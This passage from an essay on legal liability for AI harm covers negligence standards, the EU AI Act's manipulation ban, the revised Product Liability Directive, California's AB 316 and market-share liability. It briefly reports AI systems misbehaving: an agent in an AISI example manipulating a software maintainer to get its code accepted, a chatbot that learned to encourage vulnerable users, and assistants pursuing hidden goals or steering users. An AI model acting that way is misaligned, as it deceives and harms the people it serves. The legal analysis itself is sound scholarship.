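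Schneier's view that governments should regulate the people behind AI rather than the AI itself fits well with Ayres and Balkin's. Regulation can take effect before anyone is hurt, while people usually can't sue until someone has been harmed. His proposed duty to act in the user's interests would also make the biased phone-contract assistant unlawful without anyone having to prove why it was biased.

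Under both replies, it is hard to decide how much care is reasonable, because nobody knows a reliable way to find hidden goals. If courts looked only at what other developers do, a careless industry would set itself an easy standard. A court avoided this problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932. Two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held the owners liable because radios were cheap and useful. A court could similarly ask whether a known test would have caught an assistant's fault at a modest cost, even if most developers didn't use that test.

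Matthias's argument has also become harder to apply since 2004. Negligence usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact event. In 2026 a developer can't easily claim surprise that an agent manipulated someone to finish a task, because AISI has published an example. That claim would be more plausible if the agent had pursued a goal that nobody could have anticipated from earlier experiments or incidents.

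### What three recent laws cover

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, puts Meta's revenue last year at more than $200 billion, so 7% would be over $14 billion.

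The words "or the effect" matter for goals that nobody assigned, because a regulator that had to prove an objective would struggle with an assistant that had accidentally learned to mislead people. The Act's introductory recitals also state that a provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. The word "purposefully" could restore part of the intent requirement, but the European Commission accepted in its February 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance by exploiting the human feedback used in training. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage vulnerable users in much this way.

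However, the ban's threshold is significant harm, which buying a slightly more expensive flight probably does not meet, even if an assistant misleads a million travellers. It is also unclear whether the ban covers failed attempts. In the AISI exercise, the maintainer refused the agent's code, so he never took the decision the agent wanted.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps people claim compensation from manufacturers, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A judge assessing a product can consider its ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the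 court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive's main limit in steering cases is the kind of damage it covers. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, damaged property and lost data. A person whose depression resulted from a defective chatbot might therefore have a claim, but someone who only lost money on a bad phone contract would not. The directive also excludes information as such from its definition of a product. A company might argue that its assistant's bad advice was only information, and the injured person would reply that the product's function is to give advice. The dispute would resemble the American one over design and content.

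Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the most obvious way to turn Matthias's gap into a legal argument. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation, and a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or say that someone else was more at fault.

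None of these laws depends on whether an AI system has goals of its own. The AI Act can apply to a feed that a company designed to exploit people and to an assistant that learned to do so by accident. This helps in practice, because a court would find it very hard to decide whether a model was pursuing a goal or repeating a learned pattern.

### Where the gap remains

A law that makes operators liable is of little use to someone who can't find the operator. The person who ran MJ Rathbun came forward by choice and remained anonymous. An American court can sometimes order a website or model provider to hand over account details, but this takes time and money, and the details may be false. In Becker's formula, *p* is close to zero for an operator who expects never to be identified, so even an enormous penalty wouldn't deter them. Platforms can help by requiring a verified person behind each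 agent's account, though that would also take anonymity away from people who use agents harmlessly.

MJ Rathbun also switched between models from several companies. If an agent like that defames someone, the operator can answer for all of it, whichever model wrote the words. But if the operator has disappeared or has no money and the victim turns to the developers, each developer can say that another company's model was probably responsible. EU law lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of several liable manufacturers, but only after showing that the manufacturer's product was defective and contributed to the harm.

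The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken a drug called DES during pregnancy developed cancer many years later and couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let them recover from several manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. This worked because the pills were essentially identical. Because language models differ, a court might hesitate to make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless one's model. Good logs of which model took which step would often identify the developer responsible, so the court wouldn't need to divide liability by market share.

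Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge. The developer can't fix faults in other people's copies, and a user may have trained the restraints out of the model. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into a product it sells can be liable for the model's defects. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to open-source systems too, but the Act puts no duties on people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist who runs a harmful agent from home may therefore fall outside it. Laws against fraud or defamation could still apply, but there may be no provider with a record of what the agent did.

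Harm that nobody could have foreseen is closest to what Matthias had in mind. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. But if no existing method could have found an assistant's hidden goal, the defence may succeed. AB 316 also leaves room for a defendant to argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

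A government could remove the defence and make developers compensate the person harmed. Developers could insure themselves, as they do against other accidents, and would have a reason to look for kinds of fault that nobody has described yet. But small developers might be unable to buy insurance against a risk that no insurer can estimate, which could leave the market to the few companies rich enough to do without it.
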